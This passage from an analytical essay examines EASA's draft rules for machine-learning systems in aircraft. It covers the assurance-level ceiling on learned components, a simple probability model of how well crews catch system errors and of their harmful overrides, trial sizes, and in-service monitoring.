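| Trials with pilots | Tests with a broad range of users to reduce errors caused by the design | From 1B, pilots also need usable explanations; at 2B, trials also compare the system's picture of the situation with the pilot's |
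| Monitoring in service | Data to record, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods | EASA words these objectives for AI-based systems in general |

The safety case depends on how often crews catch the system's errors, but none of these objectives sets a minimum rate. An applicant could therefore produce all four kinds of evidence without measuring that rate.

EASA also requires an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning (ET-01), and some of the assessment's questions cover human oversight. Answering them can reveal that nobody has thought about a stop control, but a company's answers describe its design and do not show how well crews use it.

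In slides about NPA 2025-07, EASA moves over-reliance from the ethics objectives to the human-factors requirements, where it is more natural for an applicant to measure it. For Level 2 systems, EASA keeps an ethics requirement that there be no risk of attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation, and adds that the concept of operations must not be socially unacceptable.

EASA allows extra protective layers, such as a backup system, but these cannot make up for every gap in this evidence. They cannot replace a safety assessment or, as the provision is worded, the human-factors work on teaming and errors.

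### The ceiling on learned components

EASA says it initially excludes supervised learning from components that need assurance level A or B because it has little experience with its own guidance and because nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. The limit is stricter for air traffic software, where EASA also excludes the ground levels that it places alongside airborne level C in its table.

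This ceiling excludes many Level 2 functions that control the aircraft in flight, such as automatic landing, because a wrong output could be hazardous or catastrophic. A slow auto-taxi system is more likely to qualify if its worst credible error is no more than "major".

Aircraft designers often lower the assurance level required of one part by adding an independent part that protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this for items within a learned component. A conventional monitor might make a learned landing system much safer, but it would not bring the learned part's required assurance level below the ceiling.

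Assumptions about the crew could still bring a learned system below the ceiling, because a severity rating depends partly on what pilots can be expected to do. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which corresponds to level C, on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. If a company made the same assumption about a learned system, its item would start at level C, and EASA's ban on reducing the level would not apply. An optimistic assumption about pilots could then determine whether a learned system may control the aircraft at all. EASA should therefore want the strongest evidence of oversight for systems just below the ceiling.

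Later documents may make the limit slightly less restrictive. According to mefby's blog post, Proposed Issue 03 introduces a "net safety benefit", which could lower the required assurance level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. If EASA kept the limit and allowed this reduction, some functions could move from level B to level C and become approvable.

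Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor its summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions a change to the ceiling, so the limit in Issue 02 remains the agency's latest finished position. The exception would be hard to use at first, because a company can't easily prove a safety benefit for a system that nobody has flown yet.

### An illustrative model of oversight

A simple model shows what the evidence has to establish. It uses four probabilities:

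- p: the system makes an error;
- d: the crew corrects an error in time;
- f: the crew wrongly overrides a correct action;
- c: such an override causes harm.

If every uncorrected error is harmful, then:

harm per decision = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)fc

The first term is the harm from errors that the crew misses, and the second is the harm that the crew causes by intervening. Suppose p is 0.001, d is 0.9, and f and c are both 0.01. In a million decisions, the system makes 1,000 errors and the crew misses 100 of them. The crew also overrides about 10,000 correct actions, and about 100 of these overrides cause harm. The total is about 200, compared with 1,000 without a crew to intervene.

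These values are far too high for serious harm in an airliner, but with the same proportions, an applicant that studied only missed errors would overlook half the harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can introduce errors.

The model also shows how a better system can fail to improve safety. Pilots tend to check reliable automation less, so d may fall as p falls. The table keeps f and c at 0.01.

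| System errors | Errors the crew corrects | Missed errors per million decisions | Harmful overrides per million decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 70% | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If the manufacturer halves the error rate and the crew's miss rate doubles, the first term doesn't change. If the miss rate triples instead, the improved system does more harm than the old one. The system in the last row is ten times as reliable as the one in the first, but the total is the same because the crew no longer corrects any of its errors.

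The last row is too pessimistic in one respect, because a crew that never corrects an error would probably also make few wrong overrides, which would lower the second term. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to act. If pilots act on weaker evidence, they catch more errors but also interrupt more correct actions. Suppose a training course raises d from 0.9 to 0.95 and f from 0.01 to 0.03. Missed errors fall from 100 to 50, but harmful overrides rise from 100 to 300. The detection rate alone would make the course look successful, because it doesn't count harmful overrides.

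Taken literally, the model could be used to justify removing the override. Oversight reduces harm only if pd is greater than (1 − p)fc, and with the original values this is no longer true once the system errs less than about once in 9,000 decisions. But the model gives all harms equal weight, even though a missed error might destroy the aircraft and a harmful override might break a cabin attendant's ankle. An applicant would have to weight each term by severity before drawing any conclusion about the pilot's authority, and would need good evidence for all four numbers.

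### How many errors a trial needs

If a system errs once in 1,000 decisions, researchers would have to watch about 100,000 decisions to see 100 errors, so they have to insert errors deliberately. Even then, a small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often crews catch errors. If 18 of 20 crews catch an inserted error, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Many of the cockpit experiments on surprise and skill used about 20 pilots, which is enough to show that a problem exists but not to set a detection rate for a safety assessment.

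To show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of errors, a company needs 29 crews in a row to succeed. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% takes 59 crews, and 99% takes 299, or about 600 airline pilots. A good design can also fail this test. If crews catch 95% of errors, the chance that all 29 succeed is only about 23%, so a company that expects some misses would need to plan a larger trial from the start.

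Only the first error shown to a crew is a fair test of an unexpected failure, because the crew then expects more. Showing each crew ten errors to save money therefore gives only one such test per crew.

The conditions tested matter as much as the number of crews. Suppose that 10% of approaches take place in fog, where the system errs 5.5 times in 1,000 and crews catch half the errors. In clear air it errs once in 2,000, and crews catch about 94%. Averaged over all approaches, the system errs once in 1,000 and the detection rate is 90%, as in the first example. But crews now miss about 300 errors in a million approaches instead of 100, because most of the errors occur where crews are worst at catching them. Applicants should therefore choose trial scenarios according to where the system is likely to err. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case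 conditions, which would help to expose a trial flown mostly in good weather.

### Crews who expect a failure

Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, so they watch more closely than on a routine flight and may have a response ready. If crews catch 90% of errors in the trial but only 70% in service, the share they miss rises from 10% to 30%, which triples the first term of the model.

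Surrounding each error with correct decisions can reduce the crews' expectation of failure during the trial, but not remove it. If each of 29 crews flew 100 five-minute approaches with one error among them, the trial would take a little over eight hours per crew, or about 240 hours in all, which a large manufacturer could manage. Matching an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about 83 hours per crew, and few airlines would release pilots for that long.

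The trial also gives a rough estimate of f, the share of correct actions that crews wrongly override. It contains almost 2,900 correct approaches, so if f is 1%, it should produce about 29 wrong overrides. Some of the correct actions should look surprising, as when the system brakes for something the pilot hasn't yet seen, because pilots are most likely to override these wrongly.

Several other precautions are easy to take. The company can recruit line pilots who did not help to develop the system, including some who haven't practised with it for months. It can tell them that the session is about fuel planning or radio work, and explain the real purpose afterwards. It can introduce the error late in the session, when the pilots have other tasks. It should also set the pass mark beforehand, because once it has seen two slow responses, it will easily find reasons to call them unusual.

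### Monitoring in service

Because a trial can't reproduce months of uneventful flying, the applicant has to keep checking its assumptions after approval. EASA asks applicants to decide what data to record (SA-02) and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design assumptions still hold (SA-03). Organisations must run a continuous safety assessment based on operational data and in-service events, and correct the problems they find (ORG-03).

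A pilot corrects one wrong action in real time, while developers provide what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. They look for patterns across many flights, including slow declines that no single crew would notice, and may retrain or redesign the system.

An applicant cannot show that oversight works just by counting overrides. Suppose 100 aircraft each use auto-taxi four times a day, and treat each taxi as one decision with the model's original values. The fleet would taxi 146,000 times a year. Crews would correct about 131 errors and miss about 15. They would also wrongly override about 1,460 correct actions, so only about 8% of overrides would be justified. If the number of overrides falls the next year, the system may have improved, or the pilots may have stopped paying attention.

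To tell these apart, analysts have to look for errors that nobody overrode. Many leave no obvious trace, because an aircraft that fails to stop at a stop line does no harm if the crossing taxiway is empty. The company could replay recorded sensor data through a more accurate detector, or have people review a random sample of taxi movements. With 100 aircraft, a fall in d from 90% to 80% would double the missed errors from about 15 a year to about 29, and analysts could see that change if the review found most of them. With ten aircraft, there would be about three missed errors a year instead of one or two, which could easily be chance.

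Proposed Issue 03 also allows what mefby calls "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. If the system's outputs have no effect on the aircraft, this is a safe way to estimate p. It cannot be used to estimate d or f, because the pilot has no action to override.

### Criticism of the proposed rules

Until EASA answers the comments on NPA 2025-07, it will not be clear which objections will change the rules. ECA and IFALPA, which represent pilots, set out their position in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) during the consultation, a month after EASA published the proposal. They accept that AI can strengthen decision-making, but insist that humans keep full control and accountability in all operations. Taken literally, that principle would rule out Level 2B.

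ECA and IFALPA also ask for "calibrated trust" and for training that preserves pilots' core skills. Calibrated trust is close to what the oversight model measures, since a pilot who has it rejects wrong actions and leaves correct ones alone. EASA could make calibrated trust a requirement by having every Level 2 applicant report the detection rate and the rate of wrong overrides, with confidence intervals and the number of crews tested.
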